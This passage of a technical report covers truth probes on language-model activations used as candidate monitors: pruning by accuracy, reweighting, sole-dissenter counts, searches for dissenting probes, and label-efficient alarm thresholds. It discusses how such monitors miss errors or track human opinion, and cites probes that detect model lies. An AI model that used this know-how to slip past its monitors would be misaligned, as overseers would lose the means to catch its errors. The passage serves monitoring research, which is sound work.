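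Scores far below 0.5 deserve attention for the same reason. A weak probe scores near 0.5, whereas a score near 0, like that of Jayabahu's ally-trained probes on rival trials, shows a strong signal in the wrong direction. Flipping those probes' answers would correct them on rival trials but make them wrong on ally trials.

### An accuracy floor

The obvious test for weak candidates is accuracy on trusted labels. If Aᵢ is the accuracy of candidate i and A_best is the highest accuracy in the set, the rule keeps every candidate with

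Aᵢ ≥ A_best − ε,

where ε is the tolerance. Researchers call the set of models that pass a rule like this a Rashomon set.

A few labels are enough to remove probes that guess at random. Suppose a probe needs at least 17 correct answers out of 25 to keep its vote. This rule keeps 5% of probes that guess and removes 5% of those that are 80% accurate. With 100 labels and a floor of 65%, both error rates are below one in 500.

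Telling good probes apart is much harder. If two probes have true accuracies of 80% and 75% and their errors are independent, the difference between their scores on 100 labels has a standard error of about six percentage points, which is larger than the five-point gap in their true accuracies.

| Trusted labels | How often the 75% probe does at least as well as the 80% probe |
|---|---|
| 25 | 40% |
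| 100 | 22% |
| 400 | 5% |

Detecting this difference with the usual 80% power at the 5% significance level takes about 1,100 labels. Fewer are needed when the probes' errors overlap, because items that both get right or both get wrong cancel out. If the probes disagree on only 15% of items, about 470 labels are enough, which is still more than most projects with a handful of trusted labels can collect.

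The size of ε should reflect both this noise and the number of candidates. With ten candidates that are all 80% accurate, the luckiest will score about 86% on 100 labels, and the right candidate may be one of the unlucky ones. To keep it 95% of the time, ε has to be about 14 percentage points if the errors are independent, or about 10 if their correlation is 0.5. Even a 14-point tolerance would set the floor at about 72% here, which a guessing probe would almost never reach.

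### The case against pruning by accuracy

Because people supply the labels, scoring by accuracy favours the probe for "what a human would say" over the right candidate, which tracks what the model represents as true. Suppose people mislabel three of 100 statements. A perfect probe for human opinion reproduces the three mistakes and scores 100%, while the right candidate scores 97% even if the model represents every statement correctly. If the model is also wrong about eight of the other statements, the right candidate's score falls to 89%. A tolerance of 10 points would then remove the right candidate and keep the probe for human opinion.

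Farquhar and colleagues argue that there is no well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know or think it knows. Accurate labels are especially hard to get when the model knows things people don't.

One way to reduce the labelling mistakes that count against the right candidate is to trust only labels for statements that people have settled by measurement, calculation or a similarly firm method. The human simulator also does well on these statements, so they don't expose it. The flag doesn't require exposing it, because both probes keep their votes and the flag fires when they differ.

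Another reply is to include labelled items on popular misconceptions that careful checking has corrected. A probe for popular opinion should fail on these, while the right candidate has a chance to pass. But no choice of labelled items can rule out a probe for "what a careful checker would say", because by definition it agrees with every label that careful checkers produce.

The most convincing reply is to use accuracy only to exclude candidates near chance. The objection is decisive against choosing the most accurate probe, and against keeping only probes within a few points of it. It is much weaker against a low accuracy floor, because the right candidate can fall below the floor only if the model knows almost nothing about the labelled items. Even then, the model may know more about other subjects, so the items used to set the floor should cover more than one narrow topic.

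### Transfer to new domains

A probe that works on subjects it was not trained on is less likely to depend on quirks of its training data. Levinstein and Herrmann showed that early truth probes failed even on negations, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) cites this as its reason for ranking performance on new data above that on familiar data. However, using performance on new subjects to decide which probes to remove can keep bad probes and drop good ones.

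Spurious probes can pass a transfer test. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe to separate honest answers from lies about 12 facts in one domain (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. All six transfers gave an AUC of 1.000, but the paper warns that the probe may have learned the surface structure of the answers rather than deception. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) similarly cautions that truth probes that transfer well might track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether it is true.

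*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a check for the cruder kind of surface cue. The check is to train a classifier on the wording alone, with no access to the language model, and run it through the same transfer test as the probe. The classifier's score is the "transfer floor". For Marks and Tegmark's well-known truth probes, trained on number comparisons and tested on Spanish-to-English translations, the floor was 0.49 and the probes reached 0.97, so wording doesn't explain the probes' result.

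A candidate should have to beat both chance and the floor set by the wording classifier. When the training statements used "larger than" and the test statements used "smaller than", the floor was 0.00, presumably because the number patterns that make one kind true make the other false. The probe on a 13-billion-parameter model reached 0.07. The probe on a 70-billion-parameter model reached 0.55, which is far above the floor but still close to guessing.

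Good probes can also fail on a new domain. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) concludes that different domains have separate truth directions, which would make such failures normal. But Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe worked on every domain, so a probe that fails to transfer may only have been trained on too narrow a dataset, and retraining it on more domains is better than deleting it. Ying and colleagues also found that probes trained on ordinary truth detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of Llama-70B but 0.62 in the chat version, which is a reason to repeat the test after each round of training.

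Sometimes a probe fails because of a fault in the model. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements with typos, negation, unusual word order and translation into French or Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements instead of reusing probes trained on the original wording. On simple statements in their original wording, probes on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of at least 0.96. The performance of both linear and non-linear probes fell steadily as the wording became less like ordinary text, even on questions that the model answered correctly. The same decline appeared in all four model families they tested.

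If a candidate fails on unusual text, one should train a new probe on labelled text of that kind before deciding that the candidate is defective. If the new probe also fails, the model's activations probably don't separate true from false on that text in a way this kind of probe can read, so removing the candidate would gain nothing. If the new probe succeeds, the candidate missed information that was available in the activations.

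A refitted probe should join the list as a separate candidate. Jayabahu compares refitted probes with a frozen one across 14 system prompts. On rival trials, the refitted probes ranged from almost backwards to perfect, but the frozen probe's AUROC never fell below 0.875. Someone who refitted the probe each time and counted the results as one candidate might have concluded that the candidate was wildly unreliable, when the variation came from the refitting.

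A related study of lie detection shows that keeping only the best all-round probe can mean worse detection than using specialists. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes with many different pairs of honest and dishonest instructions and tested them on ten datasets. A standard probe averaged an AUC of 0.689. The probe that did best on a validation set of 150 examples averaged 0.721, while picking the best specialist for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is biased upward because the researchers picked the specialists by their test results. Still, on one set of lies told under pressure, the standard probe had an AUC of 0.374, compared with 0.697 for a probe trained on that kind of dishonesty. These probes target the intention to deceive rather than the truth of a statement, but truth probes for different subjects could easily follow the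 same pattern.

A candidate that works in one domain but performs at chance in others can be limited to voting where it has passed, as long as people can tell which domain an item belongs to. There seems to be no published test of this rule for a disagreement flag. The rule also doesn't cover domains without any trusted labels, where the default should be to let the candidate vote.

### Keeping every candidate above a relative cut-off

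Pass-or-fail tests discard information, since a candidate that narrowly misses the floor loses its vote just like one that misses by 30 points. Cohen and colleagues use a more gradual rule to decide which models their imitator should take seriously. Each model starts with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the imitator multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to one. This is ordinary Bayesian updating. It then ranks the models from the heaviest down and keeps the nth model if

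wₙ ≥ α (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

A small α keeps more models. The top model always passes, because its share of the running total is 1.

Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w₀, where w₀ is its prior weight. With ten equally weighted candidates, w₀ is 0.1, so an α of 0.001 gives at least a 99% chance of never dropping the true one. They recommend setting α a few orders of magnitude below w₀ but offer no general way to estimate w₀. A smaller α also keeps more candidates in the set, and they disagree more often. Their worst-case bound on requests for help grows a thousandfold when α falls tenfold.

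The theorem suits pruning, where the main concern is keeping the right candidate. But it assumes that the true model is on the list and that the observed actions come from it. This is natural in imitation learning, because the demonstrator who supplies the actions is also the target. With truth probes, the target is the truth, but human checkers supply the labels. Read strictly, the theorem's guarantee covers the candidate that predicts what the checkers would say. It covers the right candidate only as far as the two agree on the labelled items.

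Overconfidence is a more practical problem. If every probe gives its own answer a probability of 0.8, each mistake makes a probe's likelihood 4 times smaller than if it had been right. With an α of 0.001 and a single rival, the right candidate is eliminated after making five more mistakes than the rival. At a probability of 0.99, the factor is 99 and two extra mistakes are enough, so three mislabelled statements in 100 could easily eliminate it. Capping the probabilities at about 0.8 before updating allows a candidate more mistakes before it is eliminated.

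### Reweighting with a few labels

Another option is to keep all the candidates and give the better ones more weight. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, call their version HyRe. They train many output heads on one network, each of which fits the training data but may behave differently on new data, and then weight head k by

wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / Σᵢ exp(−Lᵢ),

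where Lₖ is its total loss on a few labelled examples of the new task. For classification, Lₖ is just the number of mistakes. Each mistake then costs a factor of e, or about 2.7, however confident the head was. Lee and colleagues prefer this to the usual Bayesian likelihood because a few extreme examples can dominate the latter.

The next table compares both kinds of weight for four candidates with 16 trusted labels. The Bayesian column assumes that the candidates have equal prior weights and that each assigns its own answer a probability of 0.9.

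| Candidate | Mistakes | HyRe weight | Bayesian weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 70.5% | 89.9% |
| B | 2 | 25.9% | 10.0% |
| C | 4 | 3.5% | 0.12% |
| D | 8 | 0.06% | below 0.001% |

With an α of 0.001, either column would keep A, B and C and drop D, a probe that is right only half the time. The Bayesian weights keep C by a narrow margin.

Lee and colleagues found that the best single head beat the equally weighted average in all four tasks where they compared them. With five labelled comparisons from each target, their reweighted ensemble beat the previous best reward model of its size (a model that scores answers by human preference) across 18 test distributions. They did not test truth probes, but their results suggest that even five labels can help identify which candidate to follow.

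It is reasonable to use the HyRe weights to choose the reported answer, but the measure of disagreement that raises the flag should count every candidate above the relative cut-off equally. If A and B give an item 0.95 and C gives it 0.05, C barely changes the weighted average, which is still 0.92, but the gap between the highest and lowest scores is 0.90.

HyRe weights exclude good candidates too easily when there are many labels. With an α of 0.001 and one rival, a candidate drops out once it has made seven more mistakes than the rival, whether there are 16 labels or 1,000. If two probes are each 80% accurate and err independently, the right one falls at least seven mistakes behind by chance about one time in eight with 100 labels and more than one time in three with 1,000. Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the labels follow the right candidate's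 own probabilities, which rules out an equally accurate rival that errs on different items. With hundreds of labels, an accuracy floor with a stated tolerance is safer.

Another option is to repair a candidate instead of removing it. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) find the two models that disagree most, check which does worse on the labelled items where they differ, and move its predictions towards the labels and the average of all the models. Repeating these steps often brought disagreement close to zero. That helps a lender who wants consistent decisions, but it would stop a disagreement-based flag from working, because a correct minority would also move towards the majority. Another of their methods changes labels that contradict the models' average prediction. If truth probes shared a mistake, this method would overwrite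 the labels that reveal it.

### Counting sole dissenters

Before removing a candidate, it helps to know how many flags it causes. Under the sign rule, these are exactly the items on which it alone votes against all the others, because those flags would disappear if it lost its vote. One can count them by running all the candidates on a large set of unlabelled items. The count needs at least three candidates, since with only two, every disagreement would count equally against both. For the probability gap, the equivalent count is the number of flags that disappear when one recomputes the gap without the candidate.

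Suppose six candidates vote on 1,000 items and the sign rule flags 140.

| Candidate | Items on which it is the sole dissenter |
|---|---|
| A | 4 |
| B | 6 |
| C | 9 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 12 |
| F | 71 |
| At least two votes on each side | 35 |

Half of the flags depend on F alone, and removing it would cut the total to 69. Removing any other candidate would save at most 12 reviews, which is hardly worth the risk of losing the right candidate. The accuracy of A to E barely matters for this decision, so there is no need to use labels to measure it.

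Whether to remove F depends on how often it is right when it stands alone. People can estimate this by checking a random 20 of the 71 items where it does. A random 20 from all 1,000 items would include only one or two of these, so people would learn far less about F from it. If F is right on three of the 20, it alone catches roughly 11 errors among the 71 items, or one for every six or seven reviews, which would easily justify its vote in most uses. If F is right on none, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 14%, or about ten of the 71 items. Removing it is then reasonable for routine claims, but riskier where a single missed error could be serious.

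If the search returned F twice, the two copies would vote together, so neither would ever be the sole dissenter and the count would be zero for both. Near-copies should therefore count as one candidate. The count should also be repeated after each removal, because a probe that shared its dissents with the removed one may now be the sole dissenter.

A high count of lone dissents is not by itself evidence of a bad probe, because a correct candidate would produce the same pattern as F if the other probes tracked human opinion on questions beyond human knowledge. A candidate with a high count can lose its vote if people can check some of its lone dissents and it is nearly always wrong. If they can't check any, it should keep its vote unless it has failed another test, for example by following a planted "Banana".

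## When there are too many candidates to list

If thousands of probes pass the tests, a list can include only some of them and may leave out the one that would have disagreed. Marx and colleagues produced 1,100 linear classifiers on their COMPAS data by varying the penalties in logistic regression. The sufficiently accurate ones disagreed about 10% of people, compared with 44% when they searched every possible linear classifier.

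A similar search could replace the list of truth probes. For each new item, the system would look for the probe that does best on all the tests while giving the opposite of the reported answer. If that probe does almost as well as the best probe overall, the tests don't settle the answer, and the system flags the item. If it does badly, no good probe of that type gives the opposite answer. No published work seems to have tested this on truth probes, so the evidence comes from ordinary classifiers and algebra.

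### Roger's consistency score

Fabien Roger proposed a search of this kind while arguing that truth-like features may be too numerous to list. The score rates whether an input is bad:

is_it_bad(x) = max consistency(p), over all probes p with p(x) ≠ p(obviously good inputs).

Training a probe under this constraint finds the maximum without listing the features. The comparison with obviously good inputs is needed because consistency does not fix a probe's orientation. Without it, reversing any good probe would produce a dissenter on every item.

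For truth probes, plainly true statements can serve as the good inputs. The score is then high whenever some consistent probe groups x with the false statements, even if every consistent probe does. Measuring disagreement therefore requires two searches, one with x grouped with the plainly true statements and one with x grouped with the false ones. The statement x is contested if both searches find a good probe.

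Roger claimed that the score has no false negatives, meaning that it is high for every input the model takes to be bad. The argument is short. If the right candidate puts x on the bad side, it is one of the probes the search can choose, so the maximum is at least as high as that candidate's own consistency. Other probes can only raise it. But this relies on several assumptions:

- The right candidate belongs to the class of probes searched, such as linear probes on one layer.
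- Its consistency is above the threshold for a flag. A model that handles negations badly could break this assumption.
- It puts all the "obviously good" inputs on the same side, so people must have chosen inputs that the model also takes to be good.
- Training finds the best dissenter, or something close to it. CCS can end at different probes from different random starts, and a poor start could make the score too low.

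Even then, the claim covers only what the model represents as true.

The score can produce false positives, because a probe for human opinion may flag an input as bad when the model correctly represents it as fine. Roger thought this acceptable for many applications, and suggested choosing inputs that maximise outcome(x) − C × is_it_bad(x), where C is a large constant. A system choosing among many plans loses little by rejecting some sound ones, as long as other good plans remain. A factual question offers no alternatives to choose from, and someone has to review each false alarm. Maximising also makes failures in the search for probes matter more, because it favours any bad plan for which training failed to find a probe that flags it.

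Roger added the condition that some preference for prominent or simple features must exclude uninteresting probes without excluding the truth. Most of the difficulty is in finding such a preference. In Roger's example of a model with a separate activation for each fact, reversing the weight for any one fact gives a perfectly consistent probe that disagrees on that fact. Without the preference, nearly every item would therefore get the maximum score.

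### Refitting with a forced answer

Watson-Daniels and colleagues developed a matching method for ordinary classifiers with labelled data. It works as follows for one item:

1. Fit a baseline model by logistic regression, and record its loss L₀ and the probability p₀ it gives the item.
2. Choose a grid of target probabilities. Watson-Daniels and colleagues used 0.01, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, then 0.99.
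3. For each target p below p₀, refit the model to minimise the loss while giving the item a probability of at most p. For each target above p₀, require at least p instead.
4. Keep each refitted model whose loss is at most L₀ + ε.
5. Take the lowest and highest probabilities that the remaining models give the item. These estimate its viable prediction range.

Suppose the baseline has a loss of 0.300 and gives an item a probability of 0.85, and ε is 0.01, so candidates can have a loss of up to 0.310. If forcing the probability down to 0.4 raises the loss to 0.308 and forcing it down to 0.3 raises the loss to 0.315, only the first model stays. The item's range then extends down to 0.4, which is a sign disagreement because 0.4 and 0.85 are on opposite sides of 0.5. A flag based only on signs needs one refit per item, with the target at 0.5.

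Requiring σ(θ·φ(x) + b) ≤ p is the same as requiring θ·φ(x) + b ≤ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is a linear condition on the weights. The problem therefore stays convex, so training can't get stuck in a false minimum, as it can in a search that uses the CCS loss. If ε applies to AUROC instead of the loss, the method can underestimate the range, because the dissenter with the lowest loss may not have the best AUROC.

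Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, do the same with error rates. They force the opposite label on an item, refit, and call the increase in training error the "disbelief index". A low index means the opposite label fits the training data almost as well, so the classifier should abstain. They prove that, with a suitable threshold, there is a high probability that every accepted answer matches that of the most accurate classifier in the class.

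This guarantee is hard to apply to truth probes. It assumes that the labelled items are a random sample of the same kind of items as the new ones, but people can usually label only the easier questions. The probe that best matches human labels may also be one that tracks human opinion rather than truth. The threshold is also very high. For straight lines in two dimensions and 95% confidence, the formula requires the error rate to rise by 32 percentage points before the classifier answers, even with 10,000 labels. With 100 labels, the required rise is more than 100 points, so the classifier would always abstain.

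The index is more useful for ranking items. Wiener and El-Yaniv tested an approximate version on six medical datasets, with 100 training examples each. With linear classifiers, abstaining on the items with the lowest index left fewer errors than abstaining on those nearest the cut-off in five datasets, and about as many in the sixth. On the Pima dataset, abstaining on items nearest the cut-off never got the error rate below 8%, however many items were rejected, while using the index brought it down to zero. A crucial difference from the language model setting is that these datasets have far fewer features than a language model has activations.

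### Why an unrestricted search flags everything

Suppose there are fewer labelled items than activations, and no item's activations are a weighted sum of the others'. Some linear probe θ then fits every label, and the activations φ(x) of a new item have a part v at right angles to the activations of every labelled item. Replacing θ with θ + c·v leaves all the labelled scores unchanged but changes the new item's score by c|v|². The probe therefore classifies the new item as true when c is large and positive, and as false when c is large and negative.

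Both probes fit every label equally well, so the disbelief index is zero and even a tolerance of zero doesn't exclude the dissenting probe. With 600 labels and 8,192 activations, this happens on essentially every new item, including "Paris is in France" if it isn't labeled.

Adding labels helps slowly. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, calls a new point ambiguous if some planes that separate the labelled points put it on one side and others put it on the other. Let N be the number of labels and D the number of adjustable weights, including the constant. If every separable labelling is equally likely, the probability of ambiguity is

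C(N, D − 1) / C(N, D), where C(N, D) = 2 Σ (N − 1 choose k), summed over k from 0 to D − 1.

With N labelled statements and D probe weights, the probability that probes fitting every label can disagree about a new statement is exactly 1 when N is less than D. For a probe with 8,192 activations and a constant, it is still about 99% with twice as many labels as weights, and 50% with three times as many. Reducing it to 10% takes about 90,000 labels. Cover's calculation ignores the clusters that true and false statements usually form, so real probes may need fewer labels. But when N is less than D, the probability is 1 for any labelling.

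More labels do not always solve the problem, even in two dimensions. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, assume error-free labels and reject an item if linear classifiers that fit every label can disagree about it. In one of their examples, true items lie on one arc and false items on another, with the arcs bulging towards each other. For any new point, a straight line can separate it from the labelled points on its own arc and put it on the same side as the other arc. The method therefore rejects every new item, however many labels there are.

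Testing the dissenter on fresh items may not expose it either, because it can agree with the baseline almost everywhere else. In an example from Marx and colleagues, the baseline predicted that a person would reoffend. The best classifier forced to predict the opposite for that person had the same error rate and made identical predictions on the whole test set. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found a similar pattern in an apnea dataset. With ε at 1%, competing models could shift the risk estimates of 95.8% of people by at least 20 percentage points, but no single model did so for more than 1.2% of people, because the search was finding different dissenters for different people.

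### Making dissent costly

A penalty on large weights raises the loss of some dissenters more than others. The following example has two activations and two labelled items, a true one at (1, 0) and a false one at (−1, 0). The probe has no constant term, and its total loss is the average logistic loss plus 0.05(θ₁² + θ₂²). The best probe has weights of about (1.63, 0), so the dividing line between "true" and "false" is vertical. Three new items A, B and C all have a first activation of 1, so this probe gives each a 0.84 probability of being true.

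The last three columns show how much the loss must rise before a probe can bring each item down to the cut-off.

| New item | Tilt of the dividing line | No restriction | Norm penalty | First activation only, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0.1) | 84° | 0 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| B (1, 1) | 45° | 0 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| C (1, 3) | 18° | 0 | 0.01 | 0.38 |

These are the tilts of the probes found with the norm penalty. A probe needs only a small tilt to call C false, because C differs from the labelled items mainly in an activation that the labels give no information about. To call A false, a probe has to tilt so far that it barely separates the labelled items. The baseline's confidence is the same for all three, so it does not show this difference.

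A loss tolerance, ε, turns these extra losses into a flag. The search flags only C when ε is 0.05, and both B and C when ε is 0.2. It is better to record the extra loss itself, which is the smallest ε that would admit a disagreeing probe, and choose the threshold afterwards. A tolerance without a penalty is useless here, because the extra losses are all zero when the search is unrestricted.

The norm penalty depends on the units of the activations. If the second activation were ten times larger on every item, A would become (1, 1) and the penalty for dissenting on it would fall from 0.37 to 0.10. The penalty therefore favours features along which activations vary widely, a mild version of Roger's preference for prominent features. A stricter version keeps only the few directions with the most variation. In the example, keeping only the first activation makes the penalty for dissent the same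 on all three items, so C no longer gets a flag at a tolerance of 0.2.

That is a good result if the second activation is noise. But if the first activation tracks human opinion and the second helps to track truth, C may be the item that needed a flag. Roger's guarantee holds only if the restriction keeps the right candidate. In Schouten and Bloem's results on COPA, keeping only the top direction would have left a sentiment detector. Keeping a few dozen directions seems safer than keeping one or two, as long as there are several times as many labels as directions.

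One could also require a dissenting probe to disagree with the baseline on a minimum number of other hard, unlabelled items. This would exclude probes built around a single item and usually keep those for a real rival feature. But it would also exclude the right candidate if it differed from the others on only a few items.

A dissenter's accuracy should also be compared with that of random probes. Roger's later tests, in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, showed that random linear probes were surprisingly accurate once the answers from those below 50% were reversed, although CCS and supervised probes did better. Accuracy above 50% is therefore weak evidence that a dissenter has found a real feature.

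### Computing cost

Running a fixed list of probes takes almost no extra computation, because the language model has already computed the activations. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues report that linear probes for detecting attempts to bypass a model's safeguards add virtually no computation. Searching takes far more computation than using a list, but it can still take much less than running the language model. The estimates below assume 8,192 activations and 100 training steps per search.

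| Method | Approximate multiplications per item |
|---|---|
| List of ten probes | 82,000 |
| Formula for squared error | 67 million |
| One forced refit on 600 labels | 1 billion |
| Consistency search on 100,000 unlabelled pairs, with ten random starts | 3 trillion |
| For comparison: a 70-billion-parameter model processing one token | 70 billion |

The formula in the second row avoids refitting. *Multi-Target Multiplicity* (2023) gives an expression for the near-optimal linear model that maximises an item's prediction, and uses it with other quick checks so that only a few items need an expensive search. For a probe trained with squared error and a norm penalty, the algebra is simple. Write H for the average of φφᵀ over the labelled items plus λ times the identity matrix, where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the baseline gives an item the score s, the smallest increase in loss that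 brings the score to zero is

s² / (φ(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ φ(x)).

The same H⁻¹ works for every item, so it only needs to be computed once. To disagree with the baseline on an item, a probe has to fit the labelled items much worse if the baseline's score for that item is far from zero, but only slightly worse if the item's activations point in directions that the labelled items rarely cover.

Searches that count mistakes instead of using a smooth loss are much slower. Marx and colleagues allowed up to six hours per dataset to find the dissenting classifiers, even though the datasets had only about 20 features. If time runs out, the solver still gives upper and lower bounds on the amount of disagreement.

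Sampling is a compromise that takes less computation. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) approximates the full set of near-optimal models with a finite sample. Like any list, the sample can reveal disagreement but can't rule it out.

It makes sense to run a short list of probes first and search only on items where the list agrees, since the others already have a flag. Marx and colleagues also save every dissenter they find, and start each new search from the most accurate saved one that already disagrees on the item. If this is still too slow, Wiener and El-Yaniv suggest running the search on many unlabelled items in advance and training a second classifier to predict which items the search would reject. This classifier is fast but can miss dissenters on unfamiliar items, where the full search is most useful.

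## Setting the threshold with few trusted labels

The flag fires when an item's disagreement score is above a chosen threshold. The number of trusted labels needed to set this threshold depends on which rate it has to control, and three rates are easy to confuse. In the earlier example, the reported answer is right on 900 of 1,000 items and wrong on the other 100. The flag fires on 45 of the 900 items with right answers and 60 of the 100 with wrong answers.

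| Rate | In the example | Labels required |
|---|---|---|
| Share of items flagged | 105 of 1,000, or 10.5% | None |
| False-alarm rate | 45 of 900, or 5% | Items whose reported answer is correct |
| Error rate among unflagged items | 40 of 895, or 4.5% | A sample of unflagged items |

Controlling the miss rate, 40% in the example, requires labelled items whose reported answer is *wrong*, and a decent system produces few of them. If 10% of answers are wrong, collecting 59 wrong ones takes about 590 labels. Anyone with that many labels can use the method for false alarms below, with right and wrong answers swapped.

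### The share of items flagged

If people can review 50 of every 1,000 items, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the disagreement score on unlabelled items. With 2,000 unlabelled items, the share of new items flagged has a standard error of about half a percentage point.

Fixing this share also limits the other two rates. The false-alarm rate is at most the share flagged divided by the accuracy of the reported answers, because false alarms can't outnumber flags. If the flag fires on 5% of items and at least 80% of the reported answers are right, the false-alarm rate can't exceed 6.25%. A rough estimate of the accuracy is enough to calculate this limit. If 10% of the reported answers are wrong, a flag that fires on 5% of items must leave at least 5 wrong answers among every 95 unflagged ones, an error rate of at least 5.3%, however good the probes are.

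A threshold set by percentile keeps its firing rate only on text of the same kind as the text used to set it. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold to fire at 10% of positions in ordinary training text. The probe fired at that rate on new text from the same source, but at 3.8% of positions in number-heavy answers and 12.7% in chat instructions. The paper also warns against reading these rates as false-positive rates, since nobody had labelled the positions.

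### False alarms and the umbrella algorithm

A simple way to control false alarms is to collect items whose reported answer is correct and set the threshold so that 5% of them exceed it. With 20 such items, one is above the threshold, but 74% of the time the true false-alarm rate is higher than the observed 5%. The true rate averages 9.5%, and one time in 20 it is above 21%.

More data does not solve this. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of about 500 ordinary cases each and set every threshold so that the observed false-alarm rate was 5%. Only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true rate below 5%, because the true rates were roughly centred on the target. Cross-validation did no better. Probe researchers still set thresholds this way. For example, *The Knowing-Saying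 Gap* (2026), a study of probes that detect errors, sets one cut-off at the 99th percentile of the scores on clean samples.

Tong and colleagues propose an "umbrella algorithm", so called because it works with any classifier that produces a score. It limits the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds the target. For the flag, it would work as follows:

1. Collect n labelled items whose reported answer is correct and which played no part in training the probes.
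2. Sort their disagreement scores from lowest to highest, T₍₁₎ to T₍ₙ₎.
3. Choose a target false-alarm rate α and an acceptable probability δ of exceeding it.
4. For each rank k, calculate the violation probability v(k) = Σ (n choose j)(1 − α)ʲ αⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n.
5. Find the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ, and flag new items that score above T₍ₖ₎.

The formula comes from counting the labelled scores below q, the unknown score that a share α of correct items exceed. The threshold T₍ₖ₎ causes too many false alarms only if it is below q, which means that at least k of the n labelled scores are below q. Each score is below q with probability 1 − α, so the number below q follows a binomial distribution, whatever the shape of the scores' own distribution.

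With 100 correct labelled items, a 5% target and 95% confidence, k is 99, so only one of those items may score above the threshold. If five were allowed, matching the 5% target, the true rate would exceed 5% about 62% of the time.

If even using the highest score as the threshold gives a violation probability above δ, no threshold qualifies. The minimum sample size is therefore the smallest n for which (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ.

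| Target false-alarm rate | Correct items needed for 90% confidence | For 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11 | 14 |
| 10% | 22 | 29 |
| 5% | 45 | 59 |
| 1% | 230 | 299 |

(The text of the 2016 paper swaps the 29 and the 45, but its formula gives the values above.) If 90% of reported answers are right, collecting 59 correct ones takes about 66 labels.

At the minimum sample size, the threshold is the largest disagreement seen on any correct item. One unusual item can raise it, and the flag then misses more errors than necessary. With 59 items, the true false-alarm rate averages only 1.7%, about a third of what the target allows.

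*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) is the closest application to truth probes, using the same rule to set alarms on probes that monitor language-model agents. One test had only 23 independent cases without the behaviour that the alarm should catch, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% false-alarm rate, so no threshold qualified and the alarm never went off. Gao does not count the resulting zero false alarms as a success. A disagreement flag that stays off lets every wrong answer through, so when labels run short, it is safer to flag a fixed share of items.

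The labelled items also have to be independent. Ten statements from one document, or a statement and its negation, provide less information than the same number of unrelated statements. Grouping statements into reports also affects the workload. If each report contains ten statements and each statement has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of error-free reports will contain at least one flag.

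### Getting by with fewer labels

Tong, Xia and colleagues (2020), in *Neyman-Pearson classification*, describe a lung cancer dataset with only 31 cases of the type that the method must protect, fewer than the 59 it requires. Their alternative removes this minimum by assuming normally distributed data and calculating the threshold from estimates of the mean and spread. For a flag set using 20 correct items, the threshold from standard tables is 2.4 standard deviations above their average score, which limits flags to 5% of correct items with 95% confidence. But this guarantee depends on the normal distribution fitting the upper tail. It is likely to fit probability gaps badly, because they can't be negative and tend to bunch near zero with a long tail.

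A better way to save labels is to check only the items that can affect the threshold. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification*, do this for systems that return a ranked list of candidates, such as search results. They stop checking once the remaining verdicts can no longer change the threshold. This method took 15% to 82% fewer checks than verifying one example at a time and gave identical results.

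The same idea works for the umbrella algorithm. Suppose someone draws 200 unlabelled items at random and is sure that at least 150 of the reported answers are right. For 150 correct items, a 5% false-alarm rate and 95% confidence, the threshold is the third-highest score among the correct items. People can check items from the highest score downwards and stop at the third correct answer, which takes about six checks if half of the most disputed answers are right. If more than 150 answers are right, the threshold is just more cautious. There seems to be no published test of this shortcut on truth probes. It also only helps with false alarms, so people still have to check unflagged items to find the errors among them.

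### Errors among unflagged items

Anyone who plans to act on unflagged answers needs to know how many of them are wrong. The simplest approach is to fix the threshold first, draw a random sample of unflagged items and check them. If m items contain e errors, the upper limit on the true error rate is the value b that solves

Σ (m choose j) bʲ (1 − b)ᵐ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to e.

This b, called the exact binomial or Clopper–Pearson limit, is the error rate at which the probability of e or fewer errors is δ. With no errors, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ᵐ = δ, which is why the minimum sizes match those for false alarms. The next table gives the number of unflagged items that people have to check for 95% confidence.

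| Errors found | To support "below 10%" | "Below 5%" | "Below 1%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |
| 3 | 76 | 153 | 773 |

A good flag can easily fail this test. If the true error rate among unflagged answers is 2%, a sample of 59 will contain at least one error about 70% of the time, and then it can't support the claim that the rate is below 5%. A sample of 181 can support that claim with up to four errors, and it will contain four or fewer about 70% of the time.

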